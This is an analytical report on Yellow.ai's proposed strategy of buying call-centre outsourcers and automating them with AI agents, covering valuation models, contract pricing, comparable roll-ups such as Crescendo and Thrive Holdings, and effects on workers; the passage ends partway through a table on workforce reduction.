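Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to *Services*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia. A company that sells finished work rather than software tools competes for the larger services budget, and The Next Web interprets Yellow.ai's plan as a bet on that budget. Yellow.ai's average client pays it about $52,000 a year, roughly what Concentrix earns from two or three workers.

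The six-to-one ratio covers services of every kind, so it is weak evidence about call centres in particular. Software companies can also now charge for completed work without owning a services business. Activant Capital's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) notes that Salesforce now charges per conversation and Intercom per resolution. By its estimate, a seller that used to earn $1,200 a year for each worker using its product can charge $10,000 for each workflow it automates. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) likewise expects software budgets to "merge with payroll". Yellow.ai could also charge for results without employing call centre workers.

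The wage budget may also shrink instead of moving to AI companies. Beliūnas (2026), who writes a newsletter on financial technology, estimates that companies spend 3 cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. The figure is probably higher in call centres. In the earlier example of 100 calls, an AI agent at 8 cents a minute replaced about $200 of American labour for $27, or 14 cents on the dollar. Even at that rate, most of the old budget would be saved, and somebody would keep the savings.

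One advantage of buying a call centre is that the new owner inherits contracts priced for human work. If automation makes that work cheaper, the owner may keep the savings until the contracts expire. A software company has to negotiate its price with a client who knows what rival AI agents cost.

Some supporters of roll-ups have a more defensive reason, according to Tower Research's *The AI Services Opportunity Starts at Zero*. They worry that running costs and competition will squeeze the profit margins of pure software companies, and they expect automation to raise those of service firms. Yellow.ai would find this argument awkward to make to Bluerock's shareholders, who are being asked to value its software at nine times revenue.

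### An owner can change the work faster than a supplier can

Contrary Research's *QXO A Vertical AI Case Study* reports that companies abandoned 42% of their AI projects in 2024, and argues that many businesses fail to reorganise their work around the software. *The Vertical AI Playbook*, also from Contrary Research, describes founders who respond by buying the business and introducing AI themselves. A supplier has to persuade a call centre's managers to rewrite procedures and change shifts, but an owner can instruct them to. Managers whose firm bills by the hour have good reason to resist a supplier, because automation reduces the firm's revenue.

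However, an outsourcer's owner controls less than the owner of an ordinary business does. *'AI roll-up' investors think services firms can trade more like software companies* (Benaich and Mrkšić, 2025) describes how PolyAI, which sells voice agents, considered buying call centres in 2019. It spent six months on the question, visited more than ten centres, got to know three large outsourcers and hired industry advisers. It decided against buying because the client would still control the computer systems and procedures, and would have to approve any AI. PolyAI concluded in a board presentation that outsourcers are "not trusted to innovate, not rewarded for innovating, and not allowed to innovate".

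Mrkšić is chief executive of PolyAI, which competes with Yellow.ai and works with outsourcers as partners, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The investigation took place three years before ChatGPT. Better AI may have made clients more willing to give permission, though it doesn't change who controls their systems. More than 35% of Teleperformance's clients already use at least one of its AI products, so "not allowed to innovate" is too strong for 2026. A supplier still needs the agreement of both the outsourcer and the client, and if it buys the outsourcer, it only has to persuade the client.

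An outsourcer that wants to automate can do so as a customer of Yellow.ai, without being bought. VIPdesk already uses the software, and its chief AI officer says on Yellow.ai's investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, that costs are down. Ownership matters more for outsourcers that don't want to automate, and they are likely to be harder to change.

A buyer also has to run the call centre. With the same revenue per worker as Concentrix, an outsourcer with $50 million of revenue would have about 2,300 workers, whereas Yellow.ai ended 2025 with perhaps 250 to 350. *Roll Up or Build* (2026), an essay by the venture capital firm Emergence, warns that integrating an acquisition takes up engineers' and executives' time just when it is needed for the product. Emergence has watched promising companies lose a year to a single acquisition.

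Emergence invests in companies that build AI-based services from scratch, so it too is defending its own strategy. It recommends developing the software and a service business around it first, and buying other firms later. Yellow.ai has had ten years to develop its software but has no outsourcing business of its own, and it would have to learn to run one while automating it.

### Purchased firms bring clients and call records

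*Unbundling the BPO* (Tan, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes start-ups that buy small service firms to get their first clients. The start-ups watch how people do the work, learn to automate it, and test their software on clients they already serve. Eventually they may give up the services and sell only software. Yellow.ai needs this approach less because it already reports 650 clients. It also apparently means to keep its services arm, for which it has appointed a chief executive.

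Clients gained by buying a call centre may not stay. Emergence expects them to leave at a higher rate than the seller's records show, because AI has cut the time needed to move a client's work to another supplier from months to weeks. It also suspects that many clients who seem loyal have stayed because they had no better alternative. It argues that a company with better AI should be able to win clients without buying the companies that serve them. It cites Harper, an insurance broker built around AI, which has to hold back demand because it can't serve everyone who applies.

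That criticism is somewhat persuasive in Yellow.ai's case, because its published client numbers don't clearly show growth. But large companies can't all switch supplier at once. A client halfway through a three-year outsourcing contract may like Yellow.ai's software but have no use for it until the contract is up for renewal.

The call records could be more valuable than the client list. They show which requests come up most often and how experienced workers handle them, which Yellow.ai would need to know to decide what to automate. Yellow.ai could also use them to train its planned industry-specific models.

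Buying the outsourcer doesn't necessarily give Yellow.ai the right to use the records in that way. Under European data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a client may use it only on the client's instructions. American law can also create problems. In February 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Google software that listened to customer service calls for other companies. The judge reasoned in part that Google could have used the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did.

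A client that wants automation will probably let Yellow.ai use its recordings to build an agent for that client. It has much less reason to let Yellow.ai combine them with other clients' recordings, particularly if those clients are competitors. A call centre's buyer would therefore have to check the data clauses in each client's contract, and should pay little for recordings it may not be able to reuse.

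### Small outsourcers are cheap

Benaich and Mrkšić give two rules of thumb for the price of an outsourcer: about one times yearly revenue, or six times EBITDA. The rules give the same price only at a profit margin of about 17%, and Benaich and Mrkšić put typical margins at 10% to 15%. For a firm with $50 million of revenue and a 10% margin, the first rule gives a price of $50 million and the second $30 million.

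Actual sales have varied even more:

| Outsourcer | Buyer and year of agreement | Price | Price relative to yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startek | Capital Square Partners, already its main owner, 2023 | About $217 million for the whole company, including debt | 0.6 times |
| Majorel | Teleperformance, 2023 | €3 billion | 1.5 times |
| TaskUs | Blackstone and the founders, 2025 (other shareholders rejected the offer) | About $1.5 billion | 1.5 times |
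| WNS | Capgemini, 2025 | $3.3 billion | 2.6 times |

Startek is the best guide, since it was the smallest of the four and mostly ran call centres. At its multiple, a firm with $50 million of revenue would be worth about $30 million, the same value the EBITDA rule gives. Investors have since become more pessimistic about the industry, as Concentrix's share price shows, so Yellow.ai might pay less.

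Roll-up investors hope to buy at these prices and later see the stock market treat the combined business as a software company, valued at 20 times EBITDA or more. Suppose a buyer pays $30 million for an outsourcer with EBITDA of $5 million, then triples that profit through automation. The firm would be worth $90 million at the original multiple of six, or $300 million at 20. Most of the hoped-for gain therefore comes from investors reclassifying the company, which the buyer cannot control.

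Benaich and Mrkšić doubt that it will happen. In mid-2025 they found that Concentrix, Genpact and Infosys, which all sell outsourced services, traded at 5 to 23 times EBITDA, while Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday traded at 22 to 92 times. Those figures include debt. Concentrix had AI products at more than 1,000 clients and still traded near the bottom of the range. This is good evidence that announcing AI projects doesn't raise an outsourcer's valuation, but weaker evidence about an outsourcer whose profits had tripled, because Concentrix's margin had not risen. A cautious buyer would still assume a valuation of six times EBITDA and not count on more.

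### What would happen to one outsourcer's profit?

An outsourcer with revenue of $50 million might spend $32.5 million on wages and $12.5 million on everything else, leaving EBITDA of $5 million. If Yellow.ai bought it and automated 40% of the work, the wage bill would fall by $13 million. The AI agents would cost $3 million a year to run, so total costs would fall from $45 million to $35 million.

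| What happens to clients' payments | Revenue | EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $50 million | $5 million |
| Prices hold | $50 million | $15 million |
| Clients win a 20% price cut | $40 million | $5 million |
| Clients pay by the hour, and hours fall by 40% | $30 million | −$5 million |

The software performs equally well in the last three rows. If prices hold, Yellow.ai keeps the whole $10 million saving. If prices fall by 20%, the clients get all of it. With hourly billing, the outsourcer loses $20 million of revenue to save $10 million, and more automation makes the loss bigger. It would have no profit left once it automated 20% of the work.

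Under hourly pricing, this outsourcer does worse than the one in the earlier example, which kept its margin. That example left out the cost of software and let every other cost fall with the hours. If this outsourcer could also shrink its offices and equipment by 40%, it would break even instead of losing $5 million.

The assumed wage share of 65% of revenue is close to the two thirds typical of large operators, and the assumed 10% margin is at the low end of Benaich and Mrkšić's range. A margin of 15% would add $2.5 million to each result if the difference came from lower office and equipment costs.

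The 40% is harder to check. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that finances AI roll-ups, studied 70 types of service business and picked ten in which AI could do 30% to 70% of tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Revolution in Services*. Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine* gives a narrower range of 30% to 50%, but only of repetitive tasks. Neither figure measures hours of work. In the earlier mix of simple and difficult calls, an agent that resolved four out of five simple calls would cut the time workers spend talking by 39%. So 40% is possible for a call centre with plenty of routine requests, but it leaves little room for failure.

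The running cost depends on where the workers are. At the hourly costs assumed earlier, $45 million pays for 1.5 million hours of work in the United States or 3.75 million hours in a cheaper country. If workers spend 70% of that time talking, 40% of the conversation comes to about 25 million minutes or 63 million minutes a year. An agent at 8 cents a minute would then cost $2 million or $5 million, before supervision and setup:

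| What happens to clients' payments | EBITDA with American workers | EBITDA with workers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Prices hold | $16 million | $13 million |
| Clients win a 20% price cut | $6 million | $3 million |
| Clients pay by the hour | −$4 million | −$7 million |

The remaining workers would also have a harder job. If they needed 10% more pay to stay, each result would fall by another $2 million.

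General Catalyst wants the companies it backs to double their profit margins, often to between 30% and 40%. The model outsourcer reaches 30% if its prices stay the same and the agents cost $3 million. To reach 40%, it would have to automate about 60% of the work without lowering any client's price.

### How long would clients pay the old price?

Clients are likely to ask for a lower price because they can buy AI themselves. Tan, of Andreessen Horowitz, expects AI to let companies take outsourced work back in-house, though the firm has an interest in that view because it invests in companies that sell AI agents.

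A client that pays the model outsourcer $1 million a year for American workers could buy an AI agent from another supplier, move 40% of the work to it and pay the outsourcer by the hour for the rest. The agent would cost about $125,000, at 99 cents for each resolved four-minute call, and the remaining human work would cost $600,000. The client would save more than 27%, so a 20% discount from the outsourcer might not be enough to keep the client.

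If the workers were abroad, the same budget would cover many more calls, so the agent would cost about $312,000 and the client would save only 9%. Yellow.ai could probably hold its prices better at an outsourcer with workers abroad, even though automation saves less there. In either case, a client with the skills to build its own agent could save much more.

An existing contract protects the price only briefly. Benaich and Mrkšić report that terms of three years or less have become increasingly common, where ten years was once normal. If an outsourcer's contracts all last three years and started at different times, the average client has 18 months left when Yellow.ai takes over. Suppose automation takes a year and every client demands the full 20% cut at renewal. Clients would then pay the old price for an average of only eight months after their agents were ready, and the $10 million yearly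 saving would bring in about $6.7 million in that time.

Getting there could easily cost more than that. Three months' severance for every worker whose job the software replaced would cost $3.25 million. If connecting the agents to clients' systems cost another $5 million, Yellow.ai would spend more than $8 million to earn $6.7 million. Savings during the first year would help, and so would shedding jobs gradually. If workers resigned at the rate TaskUs reports for its longer-serving staff, 26.6% a year, an outsourcer that stopped hiring would shrink by 40% in about 20 months without dismissing anyone. But the people who left might not be those whose work the software had taken over.

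The plan therefore depends on contracts that charge per call or per resolved case and let the outsourcer use AI. The contracts must also run for at least two years after the AI agents are in place, without a right to cancel at short notice. Few outsourcers are likely to have many such contracts. Concentrix, for example, bases most of its prices on local labour costs, and many of its clients can leave at will.

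Yellow.ai could try to negotiate such contracts after the purchase. It might offer clients an immediate 10% price cut in return for a new three-year contract priced per resolved case. In the first version of the model, EBITDA would then double to $10 million, and clients would save money without managing an AI project. Crescendo, another company that combines AI agents with human workers, already charges per resolved case and ties payment to speed, quality and satisfaction, according to Sacra's *Crescendo Moves to Per Solve Guarantees*. The drawback is that the provider bears the cost whenever its AI agent fails.

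Emergence objects to inherited contracts for almost the opposite reason. Its example is an outsourcer that processes paperwork for medical practices at a fixed $100,000 a year. A buyer that automates the work can keep the cost saving, but can't charge more for doing the job faster and with fewer mistakes. That is a fair point about growth, but a fixed price is the best contract available to a buyer that has just paid $30 million and needs the money back.

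### How many outsourcers could Yellow.ai afford?

The merger would bring in about $205 million before fees if nobody redeems, or $47.5 million if 90% of the public shares are redeemed. If Yellow.ai spent all of it on outsourcers like the model one, it could buy this many:

| Cost of each outsourcer | With $205 million | With $47.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million (six times EBITDA) | 6 | 1 |
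| $38 million (the same, plus severance and integration) | 5 | 1 |
| $50 million (one times revenue) | 4 | 0 |

If Yellow.ai kept half the cash for its software and sales, it could afford two outsourcers at $38 million each if SPAC shareholders redeemed no shares, but none if they redeemed 90%. In that case it could look for smaller outsourcers, but these tend to depend on fewer clients, and integrating each one would still take managers' time.

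Yellow.ai could reduce the cash it needs upfront by paying partly in its own shares, although that would be expensive if the share price fell after the merger. It could also borrow against the outsourcer's profits, which would be dangerous if clients paid by the hour. Or it could delay part of the payment and make it conditional on clients staying. The last option suits this plan best, because the seller knows better than the buyer which clients are about to leave.

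Even one purchase would change what shareholders own. The August announcement promises a "pure-play enterprise agentic AI platform", but after buying the outsourcer modelled in this report, the merged company would get about 60% of its revenue from outsourcing.

A purchase of that size could also affect what goes in the Form S-4, because SEC rules can require separate audited accounts for any business that a company will probably buy and that is large compared with the buyer. The form must also describe the main risks to investors. The most useful disclosures would be any agreed purchases or loans, and how much cash Yellow.ai would need before it started buying call centres.

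### Clients and competitors could object

Buying a call centre can give its clients a chance to renegotiate before Yellow.ai has automated anything. If Yellow.ai buys the company's shares, the contracts usually stay in place, but some have change-of-control clauses that require the client's consent or let the client leave. If Yellow.ai takes over only the contracts, it will often need each client's approval. Clients will have read that the new owner plans to replace workers with software, and may ask for their share of the savings in advance.

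Yellow.ai would also compete with some of its customers. If it bought an outsourcer similar to VIPdesk, the two could bid for the same contracts. VIPdesk might worry that its supplier knew how many customers contact its clients and how much of the work it had automated. It might also wonder whether Yellow.ai's own call centres would get new features first or pay less for the software.

Contract terms and separate teams could reduce these worries, and the planned division between "AI Services" and the "Yellow.ai Platform" might help. But VIPdesk could move to a supplier that doesn't compete with it. PolyAI, which chose to work with outsourcers instead of buying them, could present itself as a neutral alternative. If outsourcers provide much of Yellow.ai's $34 million of revenue, the first acquisition could put some of it at risk.

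## How have others fared who bought service firms to automate them?

Investors have given other companies billions of dollars to buy service firms and automate them. None of the best-known buyers have published audited figures showing that automation raised profits at the firms they bought. The closest parallel to Yellow.ai's plan is Crescendo, a San Francisco start-up that bought the outsourcer PartnerHero in 2024. Crescendo has since reported that its recurring revenue doubled, but it still sells the work of PartnerHero's people. Most roll-ups from before the AI boom disappointed their investors, including one in which a SPAC bought a call centre operator.

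### Crescendo and PartnerHero

Crescendo introduced itself to the public in January 2024. One of its four founders, Andy Lee, had run Alorica, a large American outsourcer, for nearly 23 years. On 2 October 2024 it announced that it had bought PartnerHero, which handles customer service for businesses such as the online course seller Udemy. Crescendo had 20 people at the time. The purchase added more than 200 clients and 3,000 workers, according to Crescendo (2024).

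Crescendo and PartnerHero did not disclose the price. Co-founder Chandrasekaran wrote in *Crescendo* (2024), on the day of the announcement, that Crescendo had raised $50 million in total, partly to pay for PartnerHero. It therefore can't have paid much more than that in cash unless it also borrowed, though it may have added some of its own shares. General Catalyst led the latest funding round, which included Alorica and valued Crescendo at $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crescendo raises $50M for its AI-powered customer service platform* (2024).

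The two companies together had just over $50 million in recurring revenue, or roughly $250,000 per client. That is about five times what Yellow.ai earns from its average client, which shows why a software company might want an outsourcer's contracts.

Crescendo charges for results, so it avoids hourly billing, the method under which Yellow.ai would lose the most by automating. Chandrasekaran wrote that Crescendo concentrated on unregulated businesses because regulated ones could slow it down. At one early client, an electronics company, the AI handled 90% of questions from people who had not yet bought anything and 60% of those from people who had, without passing them to a human agent. Those results came from Crescendo's own clients before it bought PartnerHero, so they don't show how well it automated PartnerHero's work.

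The only published margin figure comes from an investor. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) says that Crescendo's software is taking gross margins on PartnerHero's clients "to 60-65% or more". Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving clients. It leaves out the cost of sales staff, software development and management, so it is always higher than the EBITDA margins discussed earlier. Concentrix's gross margin is about 35%. A rise from there to 60% would add $12.5 million a year in gross profit on $50 million of revenue, if clients kept paying the same. But General Catalyst doesn't say what the margin on PartnerHero's clients was before, or how many of them have reached the new level.

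In April 2026 Crescendo (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million, double the level 18 months earlier. That is growth of about 60% a year, far faster than any large outsourcer. The company doesn't separate growth in its existing business from growth through acquisitions. It said in 2024 that the combined business had positive EBITDA, but it hasn't published a profit figure since.

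Some of PartnerHero's clients may have left. Crescendo now advertises PartnerHero as having "150+" clients, down from more than 200 when it bought the firm, although it may have moved some clients to another part of its business or changed how it counts them. Two years after the purchase, Crescendo still treats human workers as a selling point, promising on the same web page that they are "AI-assisted" and "not replaced".

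Crescendo has also moved closer to the software business. In June 2026 Alorica agreed to offer Crescendo's platform to all its clients (Crescendo, 2026). In July Lee replaced Matt Price, Crescendo's first chief executive (Crescendo, 2026). A month later the company launched a set of programs for running a whole customer service department, including ticketing, staff scheduling and quality checks (Wilkinson, 2026).

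The Alorica agreement shows that a company with its own call centres can still sell software to another outsourcer. Yellow.ai might lose outsourcers such as VIPdesk by competing with them, and the agreement is only mildly encouraging because Alorica owns part of Crescendo and Lee is Alorica's executive chairman.

### Capgemini and WNS

The largest recent purchase of this kind is Capgemini's $3.3 billion deal for WNS. Capgemini completed it on 17 October 2025 and presented it as a way to win clients' spending on agentic AI (Capgemini, 2025). It paid $76.50 a share in cash, not counting WNS's net debt (WNS, 2025). That September, it sold €4 billion of bonds, partly to fund the purchase and partly to replace older debt, according to TechIntelPro's *Capgemini finalizes WNS acquisition elevating agentic AI operations*.

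Capgemini's financial targets for WNS are modest compared with its language about AI. Financier Worldwide's *Capgemini to acquire WNS for $3.3bn* reports that by the end of 2027 Capgemini wants €50 million to €70 million a year in cost savings and €100 million to €140 million in extra revenue. The savings equal roughly 5% or 6% of WNS's yearly revenue, compared with 20% in the earlier model of an outsourcer that automated 40% of its work. The figures aren't fully comparable, because targets like Capgemini's usually count what two companies save by merging and may leave out automation gains that go to clients. Even so, Capgemini knows this trade well and did not promise its shareholders that it would transform WNS's margins.

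Most of the earnings gain that Capgemini expected from buying WNS doesn't depend on savings from the merger. *Acquisition of WNS* (Capgemini, 2025) forecasts that the deal will raise Capgemini's earnings per share by 4% in 2026 before savings and extra sales, and by 7% in 2027 with them. The 4% comes from WNS's existing profits, which exceed the cost of financing the purchase. Yellow.ai would find that harder to copy because it can't borrow on the terms available to a group with more than €20 billion of yearly revenue.

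### Two deals from November 2026

Outsourcers can also buy AI companies. In November 2026 Fusion CX (2026), an Indian outsourcer that is preparing to list, signed a binding agreement to buy impacx, a German customer service company that relies heavily on AI. Impacx has about 250 workers and more than 270 clients, or less than one worker per client, compared with about 15 at PartnerHero when Crescendo bought it. Impacx's clients may just be smaller, but the purchase gives Fusion, which has more than 15,000 people, a working example of a call centre built around AI. An outsourcer that buys an AI company already has contracts and managers but lacks the software, which Yellow.ai would bring to the call centres it buys.

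Salesforce took the more usual course of buying only software. It agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion for Cresta, a start-up that makes voice AI for call centres (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce to buy voice AI start-up Cresta for a reported $2.7bn*). That is nine times the pre-money valuation of Yellow.ai, in which Salesforce's investment arm holds a stake. Salesforce could afford to buy many call centres if it thought owning them was the best way to sell AI agents. With Cresta, it will compete with Yellow.ai for clients.

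### Purchases in accounting, IT support and property

General Catalyst and Thrive Holdings are the best-known investors in AI roll-ups outside customer service. Sourcery reports that General Catalyst releases money in stages, first to help a start-up build the software and then, once the start-up has shown that the software automates enough of the work, to pay for acquisitions.

Titan, which provides IT support, followed that sequence, developing AI tools before it bought any firms, as CRN's *Titan Scores $74M Funding To Build AI Platform And Acquire MSPs* describes. General Catalyst led its $74 million of funding. Titan first bought RFA, a New York firm that runs computer systems for more than 400 financial companies, according to Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst backs AI-driven IT services platform Titan with $74m investment*.

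Thrive Holdings began in 2025 as an offshoot of Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm and one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings and has sent its own engineers to work there. Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses in August 2026, when it raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* (2026). Thrive Holdings' IT support company, Shield, buys stakes of 60% to 90% in local firms and keeps their managers and brands (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The old owners therefore still gain if the firm does well.

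These are the main results that the two groups have published:

| Buyer and backer | What it bought | Reported result | Who reported it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan (General Catalyst) | RFA | 38% of typical tasks automated in pilots | General Catalyst | Not given |
| Long Lake (General Catalyst) | 18 businesses by August 2025 | 25% to 30% higher productivity in managing homeowners' associations | General Catalyst | Not given |
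| Dwelly (General Catalyst) | Six British rental agencies by August 2025 | EBITDA margin doubled where its software was fully in use | General Catalyst | Not given |
| Crete (Thrive) | More than 30 accounting firms | About a third less time to prepare a tax return | Thrive and OpenAI | One tax season |
| Shield (Thrive) | About 20 IT support firms | Help desk problems solved 36 times faster | Thrive | Not given |

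Only Dwelly's figure, a doubled margin, concerns profit. It could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%, and it counts only agencies where the software was fully in use, which leaves out any where it was late or didn't work. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) reports that Dwelly has since said one manager can look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. That supports the claim of lower costs, but the figure is Dwelly's own, and the company has raised $263 million since February on the basis of such numbers.

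Shield's claim is the hardest to interpret. In February 2026 it said its tools had more than halved the median time for several tasks, according to Pulse 2.0's *Shield Lands $100 Million From Thrive Holdings*. Six months later it put the speedup at 36 times. The tools may have improved quickly, or the second figure may cover only tasks that software can finish immediately, such as resetting a password.

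The tax project offers the best evidence because its engineers explained how they measured the software's accuracy. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that read clients' documents and drafted 7,000 tax returns for Crete's accountants. The team compared each draft, field by field, with the return the accountant filed. The share of drafts with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter when the software came into use to 86% six weeks later.

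A draft that is 75% right has a mistake in one field out of four, so an accountant has to check all of it. That may be why accountants saved only about a third of their time on average, even though Srinivasan and colleagues put the software's best accuracy at 97%. They also report that accountants got through about 50% more returns, but this shouldn't count as separate evidence, since work that takes two thirds of the time can be done one and a half times as often. The team worked for Thrive and OpenAI and didn't publish the effect on Crete's profits.

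Thrive also benefits from automating tax returns rather than phone calls. An accounting firm chooses its own software and procedures, and it often charges a fixed fee for a return, so it keeps the saving when the work gets faster. It has many small clients, few of whom could automate the job themselves. A call-centre outsourcer usually has none of these advantages. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst nevertheless considers call centres especially suitable, with up to 70% of core tasks open to automation, according to *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*. He may be right about the tasks, but the share that can be automated doesn't determine whether the outsourcer or its clients keep the savings.

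### How earlier roll-ups turned out

Investors were buying up small firms, a strategy known as a roll-up, long before they could use AI to automate them. Carroll and Mui reported in *Seven Ways to Fail Big*, a 2008 Harvard Business Review article, that more than two thirds of roll-ups created no value for investors. The article is about business failures and predates today's AI, so it isn't a forecast for Yellow.ai, but roll-ups usually fail for reasons that have little to do with technology.

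A roll-up can look successful without improving the firms it buys, as long as the stock market values it at a higher multiple of EBITDA than it pays for them. But it has to keep buying to keep growing, and its purchases must get bigger each year to sustain the same growth rate. If its multiple falls to the level it pays, the gain disappears and it can no longer buy much with its shares.

Debt makes a setback worse. If Yellow.ai borrowed $20 million at 9% to buy the outsourcer modelled earlier, which has revenue of $50 million and EBITDA of $5 million, it would pay $1.8 million a year in interest. A 5% price cut would halve EBITDA to $2.5 million, and interest would take nearly three quarters of that before the company had paid for any automation.

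Loewen Group, a Canadian company, borrowed heavily to buy family-owned funeral homes across North America. It bid against a larger rival, Service Corporation International, which drove up prices, and it could not increase the number of funerals. In 1996 it turned down a takeover offer from Service Corporation of $45 a share. Loewen filed for bankruptcy in June 1999 with more than 1,000 funeral homes and over $2 billion of debt, and its shares became almost worthless. An expensive lawsuit contributed, but a company with less debt might have survived it.

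Waste Connections, the refuse company that praises Yellow.ai's software, is a successful roll-up. It started in 1997, bought hundreds of local rubbish collectors, and reached revenue of about $8.9 billion in 2024, with an EBITDA margin of more than 30%. It favours places where it has an exclusive contract or little competition, so it can raise prices without losing many clients. Call-centre outsourcers are much less able to raise prices, because their clients can often leave at short notice and expect AI to make the service cheaper.

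An earlier SPAC also built a large call centre group by buying companies, but public shareholders who stayed until 2012 lost most of their money. Global BPO Partners raised $250 million in 2007 by selling units at $8 each. In 2008 it bought Stream, which ran technical support centres, and in 2009 it merged Stream with another outsourcer, eTelecare. The shares did badly, partly because of the financial crisis, and in 2012 the main owners bought out the remaining public shareholders for less than half of the original $8. Two years later the outsourcer Convergys bought the company for about $820 million, roughly 0.8 times its yearly revenue.

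Brown, Dittmar and Servaes (2005), in *Corporate Governance, Incentives, and Industry Consolidations*, studied roll-ups of the 1990s in which small firms merged into an empty shell company that listed at the same time. These companies tended to do better when the former owners stayed involved as shareholders and directors. Yellow.ai could pay sellers partly in shares, much as Shield leaves them a stake.

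### Why investors disagree

Supporters of AI roll-ups argue that software is hard to sell to old-fashioned businesses. Contrary Research reports that Will Quist of the venture capital firm Slow Ventures considers the reward in many such industries "not worth the squeeze", because sales take a long time and a few established suppliers control prices. He prefers to buy a business outright, improve it with software, and use the extra cash to buy the next one. The first purchase is therefore a test, because it has to produce the extra cash that pays for the second. If few of Bluerock's shareholders redeemed their shares, Yellow.ai would have money for several purchases at once and so might skip this test.

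General Catalyst also argues that automation can increase demand. When Crescendo deployed its AI at a regional phone company, the number of resolved calls tripled in the first week because customers who had given up on busy lines started calling again. This helps those customers, and an outsourcer that charges per resolved call would earn three times as much. But the phone company's bill would also triple unless it negotiated a lower price, and the extra resolved calls are worth paying for only if they keep customers from leaving or lead them to buy more.

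Benaich and Mrkšić believe that the supporters misunderstand what clients are buying. They say clients pay an outsourcer for flexibility and for "someone to blame when things go wrong", and those who wanted software would already have bought it. The first point is plausible, since a client may well prefer one company that takes responsibility for both the AI and the workers, as Crescendo does. The second is weaker, because AI agents good enough to handle most calls are so recent that many clients have had little time to buy them. Benaich and Mrkšić accept that AI can improve service firms whose owners have clear control over the work, but they expect returns like those of ordinary private equity, with heavy management work and no software-style valuation.

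Valuations don't yet show whether buying service firms to automate them is a better strategy. Crescendo was valued at $500 million when it bought a call centre business in October 2024. PolyAI, which had considered buying call centres and decided against it, was valued at a little over $500 million in June 2025. Thrive's $12 billion valuation is much higher, but private investors agreed it with the company, and it hasn't been tested on a public market.

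OpenAI and Anthropic have joined with investment firms to try a third approach. Their ventures are paid to send engineers into other companies and rebuild how they work, but don't buy the companies, The Next Web reports. The client keeps most of the savings, but the ventures don't take on its payroll or have to value a business that AI may soon shrink.

### How Yellow.ai compares with these buyers

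| | Yellow.ai | Crescendo | Capgemini | Thrive Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size before the purchases | Revenue of $34 million; perhaps 250 to 350 workers at the end of 2025 | 20 people | More than €20 billion of revenue | A new holding company |
| Source of money | SPAC trust and PIPE, if the merger closes | Venture capital | Bonds | Private investors |
| Experience of the trade | One partner hired from outsourcing | A founder who ran Alorica | Already sold outsourced office work | Keeps many of the firms' own managers |
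| Public financial reports | Quarterly after listing | None | Yes, as a listed company | None |

Yellow.ai is larger than Crescendo was and has a longer record in software. It could also match Crescendo's first purchase, since even after 90% redemptions it would have $47.5 million, close to the $50 million Crescendo had raised in total when it bought PartnerHero. But Crescendo could return to the same investors for more, whereas a listed company whose shares had fallen would have to sell new ones at a low price.

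Yellow.ai has less relevant experience than Crescendo had. It has Kaushik Bhaskar, but Crescendo had a former outsourcing chief executive among its founders and a large outsourcer among its shareholders. They could help Crescendo choose a target, judge the target's contracts and find clients for the software. Yellow.ai has announced no comparable partner.

Yellow.ai would also have to reorganise its call centres while publishing its results. It is registering its shares on Form S-4, which is for companies that report as American ones do, so it would probably publish accounts every quarter. Crescendo can have a bad year while reorganising a call centre without disclosing its results to anyone outside its small group of shareholders. Yellow.ai would have to report the costs of severance and technical work, more than $8 million in the earlier model, months before most of the savings arrived.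 If its share price fell, its next purchase would be more expensive.

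## What would happen to the workers, and what does the law require?

Yellow.ai's plan implies fewer jobs at the outsourcers it buys, but the company doesn't say on its investor page or in the strategy it set out in August how many jobs would go or what would happen to the workers. Call centre workers resign so often that an owner could lose about a quarter of them in a year without dismissing anyone. So far, AI seems to have reduced call centre employment mostly by slowing recruitment. In most countries the law gives dismissed workers some notice and often severance pay, but it doesn't stop an owner from replacing them with software.

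### What Yellow.ai has said about jobs

The closest thing to a forecast for the workers is a sales claim on Yellow.ai's investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, which advertises a 50% fall in "Human Agent Headcount" beside its quotation from Ferrellgas. On the same page, Kramp of VIPdesk, an outsourcer, says its workers now "get to focus on the conversations that matter most", but doesn't say whether there are fewer of them.

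The August announcement, which the Milwaukee Sun also published, is clearer about the aim. It says the founders started the company because they believed software would develop from "tools that assist people to agents that do the work". Yellow.ai also promises to capture "the hard-won expertise of an enterprise's best people" and turn it into AI agents. At a call centre, the most experienced workers would in effect be teaching the software to do their jobs.

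As The Next Web points out, a company that buys call centres takes on their payroll and their staff turnover. Yellow.ai's managers have made large job cuts before, including one of nearly 30% of their own workforce in late 2025. The Form S-4 may give more detail about their plans for the outsourcers.

### How far could Yellow.ai get without dismissing anyone?

An owner can reduce a workforce by not replacing people who leave, moving workers to other jobs, or dismissing them. Most owners would combine these methods.

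Automating 40% of the work at the model outsourcer would remove the need for 920 of its roughly 2,300 workers. If workers resigned at TaskUs' rate of 26.6% a year, 612 would leave in the first year, equal to about two thirds of the 920.

But if the AI agents did 80% of the work for half of the outsourcer's clients and none for the rest, only half of the 612 departures would come from the automated teams. The other half would leave vacancies in teams that still needed people, and the outsourcer would have to fill them by recruiting or by retraining workers from the automated teams.

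| What the outsourcer does in the first year | Jobs removed | Share of the 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves vacancies open in the automated teams | 306 | 33% |
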